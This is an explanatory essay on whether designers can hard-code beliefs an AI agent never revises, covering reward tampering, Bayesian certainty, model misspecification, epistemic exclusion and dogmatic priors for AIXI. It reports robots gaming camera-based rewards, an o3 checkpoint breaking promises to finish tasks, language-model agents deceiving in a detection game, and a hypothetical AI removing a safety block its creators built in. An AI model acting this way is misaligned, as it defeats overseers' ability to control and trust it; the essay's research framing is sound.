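# Can designers hard-code beliefs that an agent will never revise, and should they?

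## What it means for an agent to hold a belief it cannot revise

An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a body, that takes in observations, predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses an action. Most of an agent's beliefs come from data, and more data can change them. A built-in belief is one that the designer puts in and intends to stay fixed whatever the agent observes. Researchers in AI safety have proposed built-in beliefs mostly as a way to control agents. For example, an agent that is certain nobody will ever press its off-switch has no reason to guard the switch, and one that is certain it cannot influence its own reward has no reason to try. Philosophers reached a version of the idea earlier, when they asked whether people could reason at all without holding some things beyond doubt.

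Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains it using a robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. If the +1 comes from a camera above the bin and a program that checks the picture for new cans, the robot can raise its reward by collecting cans or by holding the same can up to the lens repeatedly. Its designers would like it to be certain that nothing it does to the camera will raise its reward.

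Robots trained with camera-based rewards have been rewarded for the wrong behavior. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed at the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures about the same. On a physical arm, Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

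Both robots found the gap by trial and error, so neither needed a belief about where its reward came from. Designers want the fixed belief for a more capable agent that models the process behind its reward and can plan to interfere with that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls such interference reward tampering and distinguishes it from gaming a flawed reward function, which is what the drawer-opening arm did.

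The belief needs careful wording, since even a robot that collects a can alters its reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) supplies a notation. A state s of the world has some true value to the people in charge, called the inner reward, ř = u\*(s). The agent never sees ř. It receives r = d_s(ř), where the function d_s describes what the sensors and wiring do to the inner reward in state s. If the robot has rigged its sensor to always report 1, d_s returns 1 for every input. The designers want the agent to be certain that d_s(ř) = ř in every state it can bring about.

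The textbook setting largely assumes this. Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as part of the environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. That stipulation does not hold in an office where the robot's gripper can reach the camera. Experience would not teach the robot to leave the camera alone either. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that an agent that has to work out what its reward stands for may conclude that the goal is for the reward to be sent, and that no observation can refute this. The robot's records could not rule it out, because every can that counted also came with a reward number.

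### Where a belief can sit in an agent

A textbook agent has a handful of parts. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to various hypotheses before it has seen anything, and evidence turns the prior into a posterior. A world model uses those probabilities to predict what follows from each action. A planner searches the world model for the action with the best predicted result, and a utility function or a reward signal settles what counts as best. The step from prior to posterior follows Bayes' rule, which for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

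P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)].

Let H be the hypothesis that the robot's arm can change what the camera reports, with a prior of 0.01. The robot accidentally brushes the lens and receives +1 with no can in the bin. Suppose the probability of this is 0.5 if H is true and 0.001, the rate of random glitches, if H is false. The posterior is then 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 0.83. After one accident, the robot strongly suspects that it can change the camera's reports, and its planner can look for ways to get reward by doing so.

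Designers who want to prevent this could set the prior, P(H), to zero, which makes the numerator and therefore the posterior zero whatever E is. They could also make the likelihoods, P(E | H) and P(E | not-H), equal for every possible E. The likelihoods then cancel, and the robot's credence in H stays at 0.01 however often it brushes the lens. Something close to this can happen unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that treat human feedback as evidence about an intended reward function which they never observe. Such an agent cannot learn its likelihoods from data, so the designer has to specify them. One proposal derives them by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally, but that assumption leaves out feedback that the agent has itself corrupted.

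A designer can also fix a belief by restricting the worlds that the agent's world model can describe. If no setting of the model's parameters describes a world in which the arm affects the camera, the robot cannot consider H at all. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building in restrictions of this sort deliberately, for example by giving an agent a separate risk-assessing module whose last layer cannot output a probability of failure below some floor. However often the agent takes a risk without failing, its estimate of that risk never drops below the floor.

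The designer can instead leave the world model accurate and give the planner an edited copy in which the agent cannot reach the camera. The utility function contains no beliefs, but changing it can produce the same behavior as a belief would.

In present-day language models, a single network does the predicting, planning and valuing, and Xu and colleagues describe such a model's beliefs as implicit and entangled. To give a model a particular belief, a designer mostly has to train it, for instance on documents written as if the belief were true, and then check whether the belief persists.

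### Free beliefs and hinge beliefs

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *On Certainty*, published posthumously in 1969, that people can doubt other things only because they leave some propositions unquestioned. He compared these propositions to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, agree that Wittgenstein did not count these certainties as knowledge, since knowledge rests on them, but disagree about whether they are propositions at all.

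Cleo Nardo, in *Wittgenstein and ML*, carries the idea over to machine learning with a small example. A network receives photographs of two children's faces, each as a list of n numbers, v₁ and v₂, and has to score how likely the children are to be siblings. One design computes

score = σ(v₁ᵀ A v₂ + b),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, b is a single number, and A is an n by n matrix whose entries training can set freely. That makes n² + 1 parameters. Siblinghood is symmetric: everyone is a sibling of their siblings. Swapping the photographs has the same effect as replacing A with its transpose Aᵀ, the matrix flipped along its diagonal, so the two scores agree for all possible inputs only if A = Aᵀ. Nothing in the design forces this. Training on enough families will push A towards symmetry, because families are like that, and in practice A will get there only approximately.

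Nardo's other design stores an upper triangle U, a matrix with nothing but zeros below the diagonal, and computes

score = σ(v₁ᵀ (U + Uᵀ) v₂ + b).

U + Uᵀ equals its own transpose whatever numbers U contains, so no setting of the parameters makes Ann the sibling of Ben without making Ben the sibling of Ann. The network now has n²/2 + n/2 + 1 parameters, which for n = 1,000 is 500,501 instead of 1,000,001. Nardo calls a belief free when it is stored in the learned parameters, as in the network with A, and a hinge belief when it is built into the architecture, as in the network with U. A logic program allows the same choice, since the symmetry of siblinghood can be either a statement in its knowledge base or one of the rules it uses to draw conclusions from statements.

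After training, the two networks may answer every question about siblings alike, but they will differ if the world stops matching the belief. If the labels change from "is a sibling of" to "is an older sibling of", the network with A can adapt, but the network with U must still give the same score to Ann-then-Ben as to Ben-then-Ann. Since only one of these is right, its best policy is to answer 0.5 to both. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that its set of hypotheses does not contain the truth. Xu and colleagues define this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A model is misspecified if, for some action, even the agent's best available hypothesis has a divergence greater than zero from what really happens. For the network with U, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 per question, and training on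 more photographs will not reduce it.

Wittgenstein's hinges can change over time, whereas the designer of a built-in belief wants it to stay fixed. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright 2004) quotes the passage in which Wittgenstein likens hardened propositions to a river-bed, which channels the water but may itself shift with time. Symmetry is an unusually easy belief to build in, because algebra can impose it on a matrix. It is much less clear what matrix structure would encode "nobody will ever press my off-switch". A commenter on Nardo's essay had a similar doubt about one of its examples. The supposed hinge belief "I am currently on Earth" seemed to the commenter to be stored in a brain or a language model in much the same way as the supposedly free belief "101 is a prime number".

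### Beliefs, goals and forbidden actions

The can-collecting robot would also leave its camera alone if its goals did not depend on the camera's readings or if it could not touch the camera, and neither condition is a belief.

Sutton and Barto's robot can search, wait or recharge when its battery is low. When the battery is high, recharging would be foolish, so they leave it off the list of available actions, and the robot needs no belief about what recharging would do. Designers could also leave "touch the camera" off the list. But they can only leave out actions they thought of, and a robot that understands what the camera does might push a filing cabinet in front of it instead.

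A change of goal works differently. In the account that Everitt and colleagues give, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum over future times t of R(S_t; Θ_t), the reward that the state S_t earns under whatever reward function Θ_t is in force by then. Such an agent can gain by altering Θ_t. Put Θ_k, the function in force now, in place of Θ_t, and this gain disappears. The agent may know perfectly well how to rewrite its future reward function, but it judges the future by the present one. (It may then want to protect the present one from its own users, which is a new problem.)

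An outside observer may be unable to tell a fixed belief from a changed goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two agents betting on a coin. The first is certain the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The second gives heads its proper probability but receives the same constant reward whenever heads comes up. Losing a bet on tails therefore doesn't reduce its reward, and it too will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who could inspect the agents' probabilities for heads could tell them apart, because only the first agent's is wrong.

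A model that pursues its developers' intentions and a model that pursues high marks from its grader, the automatic process that scores it, behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by changing the models' beliefs about the grader. They finetuned copies of one model on generated documents that described the grader either as rewarding finished tasks or as rewarding honesty. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time after finetuning on the completion documents and 9% of the time after finetuning on the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents probably made honesty more salient in both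 conditions, so the gap between conditions matters more than the separate figures, and it grew from 16 points to 78. A built-in belief that the grader is out of reach would remove one way of acting on the goal of getting high marks, but the model would still have that goal.

### True and false beliefs, and what "can" and "should" mean

Siblinghood is symmetric and will stay so as long as the word keeps its meaning. Hard-coding this symmetry nearly halves the number of parameters without reducing accuracy. A robot's hard-coded belief that it cannot affect the camera above its bin would be false in most offices. The belief could also start out true, because the camera is behind a locked grille, and become false when somebody moves the camera, after which no evidence would correct the robot.

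An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how little the truth matters once a belief is fixed. Language models from six families played a game in which an honest move earned 10 points, while a deceptive move earned 100 if undetected and lost 100 if detected. Deception was therefore the better choice on average only when the chance of detection was below 0.45. System prompts gave some agents a fixed belief that detection was nearly certain and others a fixed belief that it was very unlikely. Agents who expected detection almost never deceived, even in games with no detection at all, while those who thought it unlikely deceived nearly every time, even as detection approached certainty. A prompt is a weak substitute for a belief built into an agent's architecture, since the model may only be playing the part the prompt describes, but the results match what the theory predicts for a belief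 that data cannot change. In the games without detection, a false belief kept agents honest, but the same belief would have made them needlessly forgo 90 points a round if the higher-scoring move had been harmless.

A belief is hard-coded if it survives both evidence and self-modification. It survives evidence if the agent's probability for the claim stays where the designer set it after any series of observations the agent could meet. The siblings network with the upper triangle meets this condition, because no photograph can change its belief. A belief survives self-modification if an agent that can rewrite its own code, retrain itself or build a successor ends up with a version that still holds the belief. Another of Nardo's commenters objected on this point that a capable enough agent could remove its hinges.

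Whether designers should hard-code such a belief depends on whether the harm it prevents outweighs what the agent loses by predicting less accurately, both about the subject of the belief and about anything the agent infers from it. Nardo guesses that hinge beliefs make AI safer and less capable. Xu and colleagues seek safety in priors that no experience can shift, whereas *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) locates the core risk in an agent whose knowledge, constraints and goals have stopped responding to correction. The can-collecting robot could run into this conflict. If a technician tells the robot that its arm is blocking the lens, but it is certain that its arm cannot affect the camera, it has to explain the message in some other way and has no reason to move the arm.

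## Probabilities of zero and one, and what they do to the agent's other beliefs

A robot that is certain its arm cannot affect the camera gives the contrary hypothesis, H, a prior of exactly zero. The effect is easiest to see in the version of Bayes' rule that uses odds, meaning the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose every observation is ten times more likely under H, and the robot starts with odds of one to a million. One observation brings the odds to one to 100,000, six make them even, and nine bring them to a thousand to one in favour of H. If the odds start at zero, they stay at zero after any number of these observations. A prior of one also never changes, because it gives zero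 probability to H being false.

A very small prior therefore only delays a change of mind, and often not for long. In the earlier example of the brushed lens, an unearned reward was 500 times more likely if the arm could affect the camera. Three such accidents would move the robot's odds on that hypothesis from a million to one against to 125 to one in favour. A designer who wants the robot's original belief to survive any number of accidents must give the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero.

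Statisticians generally advise against assigning probabilities of zero or one. The statistician Dennis Lindley named a rule after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, begging its members to think it possible that they were mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains that under this rule, only what logic can prove should get a probability of one, and only what logic can refute should get zero. Lindley would leave one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind. Designers who build in a belief want it to withstand any such evidence. The rule allows them to do this for the symmetry of siblinghood, but not for the robot's belief about its camera.

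A probability of zero does not always have this effect, however. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1. The probability that the bias lies in an interval equals the interval's length, so the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero. Yet this person can toss the coin many times and become nearly certain that the bias is between 0.499 and 0.501. This is possible because 0.5 is in the support of the prior, which means that every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. To stop the agent from ever believing that the coin is about fair, the designer has to assign zero probability to a whole interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6.

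Ruling out H also changes the agent's other beliefs. Whatever follows from a certainty becomes certain too, so a robot that is sure nobody will ever press its off-switch must be sure that the technician reaching for the switch won't press it. The agent must also attribute any evidence for H to some other cause. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets 50 unearned rewards in 1,000 tries with its arm near the lens. If random glitches are the only cause it can consider, it will estimate a glitch rate of about 5%. Unless its world model has separate glitch rates for separate situations, it will apply that 5% to real cans as well, and trust an accurate camera less than it should.

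### Observations that had no chance of happening

The robot could explain its unearned rewards only because its model allowed for glitches. If the designers had also made the robot certain that the camera never glitches, an unearned reward would have probability zero under every hypothesis the robot has. Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero, so ordinary conditioning would be undefined. The program might crash, produce a meaningless number or follow whatever rule its programmers wrote for this case.

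Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several such rules. *Bayesian Epistemology* describes one that treats conditional probabilities as basic, so that an agent can have a view about what would follow from an event it considers impossible. Another replaces the zeros with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. A third, due to Kolmogorov, approaches the impossible event through a series of ever narrower events with positive probability. The answer can depend on which series the agent picks.

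Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, uses Kolmogorov's theory to show how an agent could lose a certainty. John has a 2.5% chance of having a rare disease and takes a test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not he has it. He misreads the result as positive, becomes certain that it was positive, and raises his probability of disease to 19/58, or about 33%. Then he rereads the report and sees that the result was negative. He now gives a negative result probability zero, so he cannot update by ordinary conditioning. But if he has kept the conditional probabilities he had before opening the report, he can use them to lower his probability of disease to 1/742. The probabilities he holds after his misreading would, on their own, permit 0.5 or 0.9999 just as much as 1/742, so Rescorla adds a norm requiring John to keep his original conditional probabilities.

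An agent built like this could lose a built-in belief too. If the robot also stores what to believe if an impossible reward arrives, those stored beliefs may give H some probability again. Designers who want the belief to stay would have to leave out such provisions or ensure that no observation ever has probability zero, which they can do by adding a little random noise to the model of every sensor. Ba (2021) makes the corresponding assumption in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, her theory of agents that switch models. She notes that the assumption leaves no role for Pietro Ortoleva's amendment to Bayes' rule, under which an agent adopts a different model after an event with probability zero.

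Ordinary conditioning also creates permanent beliefs that no designer chose. An agent that conditions on E gives E a probability of one from then on. Rescorla's example is a scientist who conditions on an experimental result and later learns that a laboratory assistant misreported it. Richard Jeffrey's alternative lets an experience raise E to 0.95, say, and then averages over the possibilities:

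P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) P_new(E) + P_old(H | not-E) P_new(not-E).

This keeps the scientist from becoming certain by accident, but it doesn't remove a certainty that was set deliberately. If H started at probability zero, and E and not-E both had some chance, then both terms are zero, so H stays at zero.

### Learning when the prior excludes the truth

With noise in every sensor model, an agent with a false built-in belief never gets stuck. It goes on learning, and where it ends up depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes x really occur with probabilities P(x), and a hypothesis predicts probabilities Q(x), the divergence is

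D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

with the sum running over all outcomes. It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. Each observation changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses, and the average change equals the difference between their divergences. Even a tiny difference adds up. If one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than another by 0.01, then 1,000 observations will typically multiply the odds in its favour by about 22,000.

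Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when a prior rules out the truth, the posterior, under certain conditions, ends up confined to the hypotheses that diverge least from the truth among those the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models that no finite list of parameters can describe, and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior converges. An agent that has ruled out the truth therefore usually becomes confident of the least bad hypothesis it has left, rather than remaining undecided.

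Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the 75% hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. A surplus of ten heads after 100 tosses is unremarkable, yet it would move the agent's odds from even to 59,049 to one. A later run of tails could make the agent equally sure of the 25% hypothesis, and it will keep switching between the two for as long as the tossing continues.

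Suppose a robot is in a room at 20 degrees, and its thermometer reads two degrees too high, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one degree. The robot initially expects the room to be 20 degrees, give or take two, and is certain that its thermometer has no systematic bias. A second robot with the same thermometer thinks there might be a bias of about a degree in either direction. The table gives each robot's estimate of the room's temperature, with its standard deviation, after various numbers of readings that average 22.

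| Readings | Certain there is no bias | Allows for a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.60 ± 0.89 | 21.33 ± 1.15 |
| 10 | 21.95 ± 0.31 | 21.57 ± 0.93 |
| 100 | 22.00 ± 0.10 | 21.60 ± 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 22.00 ± 0.01 | 21.60 ± 0.89 |

The certain robot started with the right temperature estimate, but its readings led it to a wrong one. After 100 readings, the truth is about 20 standard deviations from its estimate. The doubting robot is also wrong, but it stays unsure however many readings it takes, because readings from one thermometer can reveal only the sum of temperature and bias. It would still revise its estimate if it got readings from a second thermometer.

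The certain robot could not have detected its error from the readings, because the hypothesis "22 degrees and no bias" predicts them perfectly and so has a divergence of zero. Suppose the robot also has an accurate thermometer, which reads 20. If the robot is certain that both thermometers are unbiased, its closest hypothesis is 21 degrees, and it will grow ever surer of a temperature that neither thermometer shows. If it is certain only about the faulty thermometer and can learn the bias of the other, it will conclude that the room is at 22 degrees and that the accurate thermometer reads two degrees low.

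### When the error feeds back through action

If the certain robot also runs the heating and wants the room at 20 degrees, it will hold the room at 18. The error is unpleasant but stays at two degrees. In other situations, acting on a mistaken belief produces data that make the mistake worse. Xu and colleagues describe an AI agent with a misspecified model as going around a loop. The agent's actions determine the data, it adopts whichever of its hypotheses fits the data best, and it then picks the actions that look best under that hypothesis. Economists call a resting point of this loop a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

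Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied such a loop for an agent who is certain of being better than it really is. In one version of their model, the average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is the agent's own ability, φ is some fact about its surroundings, e is its action, and L is the loss when the action does not match φ. Imagine a manager with an assistant. Here φ is how good the assistant is, and e is how much freedom the manager allows, which should match. In truth a and φ are both 0, but the manager is certain that her ability is 1. Let each unit of mismatch cost 0.8 (the theory needs the sharp corner at zero smoothed off, which hardly changes the numbers).

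She begins with the right amount of freedom, 0, expects an output of 1 and gets 0. Since she cannot doubt herself, she concludes that the assistant's quality is about −0.56, which would explain the result. She cuts the assistant's freedom to match that estimate. This lowers output to −0.44, and once she has seen enough of it she revises her estimate to −1.05. After the next round her estimate is −1.49. It stops falling at −5, where output is −4, which is what a manager of ability 1 would expect from an assistant that bad. If she had been unable to change the assistant's freedom, her estimate would have stopped at −0.56 and output would have stayed at 0.

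Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how output responds to the action, to ability and to the surroundings, the agent's beliefs converge with probability one to a resting point of this kind. They also find that the agent ends up further from the truth when acting correctly matters more. With a loss of 0.9 per unit instead of 0.8, the manager's estimate would fall to −10. The direction of the false belief also matters a lot. A manager who is certain that her ability is −1 gets better results than she expected and starts to overrate the assistant. She then gives the assistant more freedom, which lowers output and reduces her estimate until it settles at 0.56, with a loss of only 0.44. In this version of the model, an underconfident agent never loses more than the size of its original error, while an overconfident one can lose any multiple of it. This favours designing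 agents with built-in beliefs that underrate them rather than overrate them.

Sometimes a false certainty does no lasting harm. If a team's output depends only on a member's effort and the team's total ability, an overconfident member underrates the others by just enough to get the total right, and so chooses the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that this holds in general only when ability and surroundings affect output through a single combined quantity. The thermometer robot would be equally safe if its job were to keep the reading constant, because it would not need to separate the temperature from the bias.

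The manager might look for a mistake in her beliefs by subtracting her predictions from her results and checking whether what is left looks like ordinary noise. Heidhues and colleagues show that in the long run it does, even with infinite data, because she has settled on an action whose results she predicts correctly. To expose the mistake, somebody would have to force her to keep alternating between two amounts of freedom, because her prediction errors could not then average out to zero for both.

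Experiments with people support the theory. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found that biased participants who could experiment formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that the chance to experiment was sometimes harmful. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) also found misguided learning among people who overestimated their own ability. An agent with a prior of one has less protection than these participants had, because it cannot come to doubt itself as people in principle can.

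### Which wrong models survive a rival

Even if an alternating manager noticed that her errors did not average out, the discovery would not help her if she were a strict Bayesian, because she gives the correct explanation probability zero. On the standard theory, every false certainty therefore lasts forever. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, ask whether competition can remove false certainties that evidence cannot. In their model, each generation inherits its parents' set of hypotheses, fits it to the data that the previous generation produced, and acts on the result. Sets of hypotheses that lead to actions with higher payoffs spread. Occasionally, a few mutants appear who consider a larger set. Fudenberg and Lanzani compare the process to cross-validation, in which a statistician fits several models to one part of the data and keeps whichever does best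 on another part. Developers do something similar when they train many versions of an agent and keep the best performers.

A false model is safe from every such mutant if it correctly predicts the results of the actions its holders take. It may be badly wrong about actions they never take, but a larger set of hypotheses can't fit the existing data any better. The manager who has settled on −5 holds such a model.

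Models that fit less well can also survive, because a better fit does not guarantee a better action. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and pay a tax with a low rate up to some income and a very high rate above it. The best effort is 4. Workers who are certain that the tax is a flat percentage choose 5. Mutants who allow for a rising rate fit the data better, but all their data come from incomes near the threshold, where the rate jumps. They conclude that the rate climbs steeply everywhere and choose 3, which leaves them even worse off than 5 would, so their model dies out.

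Whether a false model survives can also depend on how often agents take each action, because their actions determine the data they see. In another example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. The true demand makes 2 much the better price, with an average revenue of 68 against 20, but the seller's hypotheses understate both the level of demand and its sensitivity to price. Suppose some sellers, the mutants, have slightly wider hypotheses. If sellers charge 2 in 35 cases out of 36, the mutants mainly correct the level of demand, which makes 10 look better to them, so they earn less and disappear. If sellers charge 2 in fewer than 97% of cases, the mutants mainly correct the sensitivity to price, so they always charge 2 and take over.

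Ba's agent uses one model at a time and switches to a rival when the rival makes the observed data more likely by a margin the agent set in advance. Ba proves that a false model can withstand every rival only if the agent can settle into behaviour whose results the model predicts perfectly, and only if the agent's initial beliefs are concentrated near that point. If those beliefs are more spread out, some rival is certain to displace the model. In a version of the teamwork problem, overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence. Unfortunately, Heidhues and colleagues' results on losses show that overconfidence is also the more damaging error.

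In games against other agents, accuracy may not be an advantage. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) considers firms that choose how much to produce and may misjudge how strongly the price responds. When there is no uncertainty about what the other players do, a player with a correct model can lose only to one whose model rules out something the correct model allows. A false certainty can change how a firm plays against others in a way that raises its profits.

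An agent could keep its fixed set of hypotheses and still hedge against all of them being wrong. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* models an agent that becomes more cautious when its hypotheses explain the past badly and less cautious when they explain it well. Such an agent would notice two thermometers that disagree. It would probably become less cautious in the overconfident manager's situation, because by the end her model explains everything she sees.

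### The basement and the number 333

A designer might prefer the agent to have no view on some subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) describes a hypothetical limit that would stop an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allow it only a crude model. Ideally, the AI would also not want a better model. For example, an AI that did not model human minds in detail would be less able to manipulate its programmers, and it would not run simulations of people detailed enough to suffer.

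Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such a limit, and he saw an obvious difficulty: most facts are linked to many others. Suppose an AI must predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. The freezer down there adds to your electricity bill, makes the kitchen floor vibrate and explains why you come upstairs with frozen peas. The AI will predict all three effects better if it uses a hidden quantity that accounts for them. Even if it doesn't label this quantity "basement", it will use it as it would have used a model of the basement.

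Hiding a single fact from an agent is even harder in arithmetic. Yudkowsky asked what it would take to build an excellent mathematician that never knew whether 333 was prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that it is divisible by 9, so the mathematician would have to avoid this check, known as casting out nines, whenever it met 333. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. Both procedures are useful for other numbers, so the designer would have to interfere with ordinary multiplication to keep the mathematician ignorant of one fact.

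Berk's theorem helps to explain why substitutes appear. Learning favours the permitted hypothesis that diverges least from the truth, and a disguised model of the basement diverges less than no model at all. The agent will therefore tend to find a disguised model if the designer's restriction permits one. If the restriction rules out every disguised model, the agent has to explain the bills and the vibrations in some other way, as the robot did when it blamed the accurate thermometer.

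Yudkowsky's own reply was that practical exclusions need not be perfect. Each would have a purpose, and some level of ignorance would be enough to serve it. Designers would not have to make an agent as accurate as possible about everything else while keeping it completely ignorant of the basement. This seems right for the example of human minds. An AI could use a simple statistical model of what its users tend to ask for, accept somewhat worse predictions, and still not know enough to manipulate anyone skilfully. The reply works less well when even a little knowledge of the excluded subject is enough to do harm. A robot with even a rough substitute for the idea that its arm affects its reward could start to act on it.

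*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* later argues against one particular exclusion, Yudkowsky's suggestion of stopping an early, limited superintelligence from thinking about distant superintelligences, such as alien ones. The worry is that they could influence it without contact, because it reasons about what they would do and want. In the essay's scenario, an AI with good values and a narrow task reads a Vernor Vinge novella in which hackers pursue an opponent who may not be from Earth. The AI realises that it, too, needs to check who its creators are. Then it notices that its thoughts fail whenever they turn to distant superintelligences. The most likely explanation is that its creators added the block to protect it, but aliens who had already tampered with it and were posing as humanity would have wanted the same block.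 To rule this out, the AI removes the block. It must then design its own defences, and its creators' work on the exclusion is wasted.

The essay concludes that making the AI robust against such influence would be more practical than stopping it from thinking about the subject, since an AI with sound defences would have no reason to undo them. It acknowledges that it has no proposal for building those defences and that its argument rests on a single scenario with obvious objections. One objection is that the AI has to notice the block, and a gap in what its world model can represent may not register as an obstacle. The siblings network, for example, does not detect that it cannot represent an older sister. Yudkowsky's basement example suggests that a capable AI might still notice the gap, because too many of its other predictions would go wrong in the same place.

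## Beliefs that survive because the agent never tests them

An AI that wrongly believed the basement was empty would keep mispredicting the electricity bill. Other false beliefs never lead to a wrong prediction, because they concern what would happen if the agent did something it never does. Such a belief can last forever even if its prior probability is less than one. The agent may think every alternative is possible and still never test the belief, as long as it expects to lose more by testing it than it would gain.

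### An agent that rules nothing out

The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, usually more to those with shorter programs. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting later rewards for less. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power and very few built-in assumptions would do.

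AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language, so somebody has to choose a language first. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, the choice hardly matters, because a different language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. But AIXI also acts, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can determine what it does for as long as it runs.

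### Worlds that punish disobedience

Their construction starts from a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. It works for any policy that a computer can follow. For the can-collecting robot, the policy could be to collect cans and never touch the camera.

Leike and Hutter then build a twin for every environment. While the agent follows the policy, the twin produces the same observations and rewards as the original, with the same probabilities. Once the agent departs from the policy, the twin gives a reward of zero at every later step, which they call hell. A program can simulate the twin if it can simulate both the original environment and the policy, so AIXI already gave the twin a little weight.

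The last step moves weight from the originals to the twins. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), each original keeps a small fraction ε of its weight and its twin receives the rest. (The 2015 proof gets the same effect with a single twin that imitates AIXI's weighted average of environments.) If ε is 0.01, the robot is about 99% sure that touching the camera would bring it zero reward forever. It still assigns a positive probability to every computable environment, including all those in which touching the camera is harmless. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to whatever "dogmatic ideology" the policy expresses.

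Leike and Hutter prove (Theorem 7) that for any computable policy and any ε greater than zero, an agent's original prior can be replaced with one that gives every computable environment positive weight and makes the policy's next action the only optimal one whenever two conditions hold. The agent must have followed the policy so far, and the average future reward it would expect from continuing to do so, calculated under the original prior with later rewards counting for less, must be greater than ε.

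The proof takes two lines. Let b be what a departure would be worth under the original prior. Since the twins behave like the originals while the agent obeys, and pay nothing once it departs,

value of obeying ≥ v

value of departing = ε × b + (1 − ε) × 0 = εb.

Rewards never exceed 1, so b is at most 1 and εb is at most ε. If v is greater than ε, the agent obeys.

The condition on v disappears if the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps. A designer can then make any policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole lifetime (Corollary 9). This works because there are finitely many possible histories, each with some positive expected reward, so the designer can choose an ε smaller than all of these rewards.

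The policy can be very poor. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones. A policy that gets only every third digit right has a value of 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 that random guessing would earn. A dogmatic AIXI will still stick to it, because 1/3 is well above 0.01.

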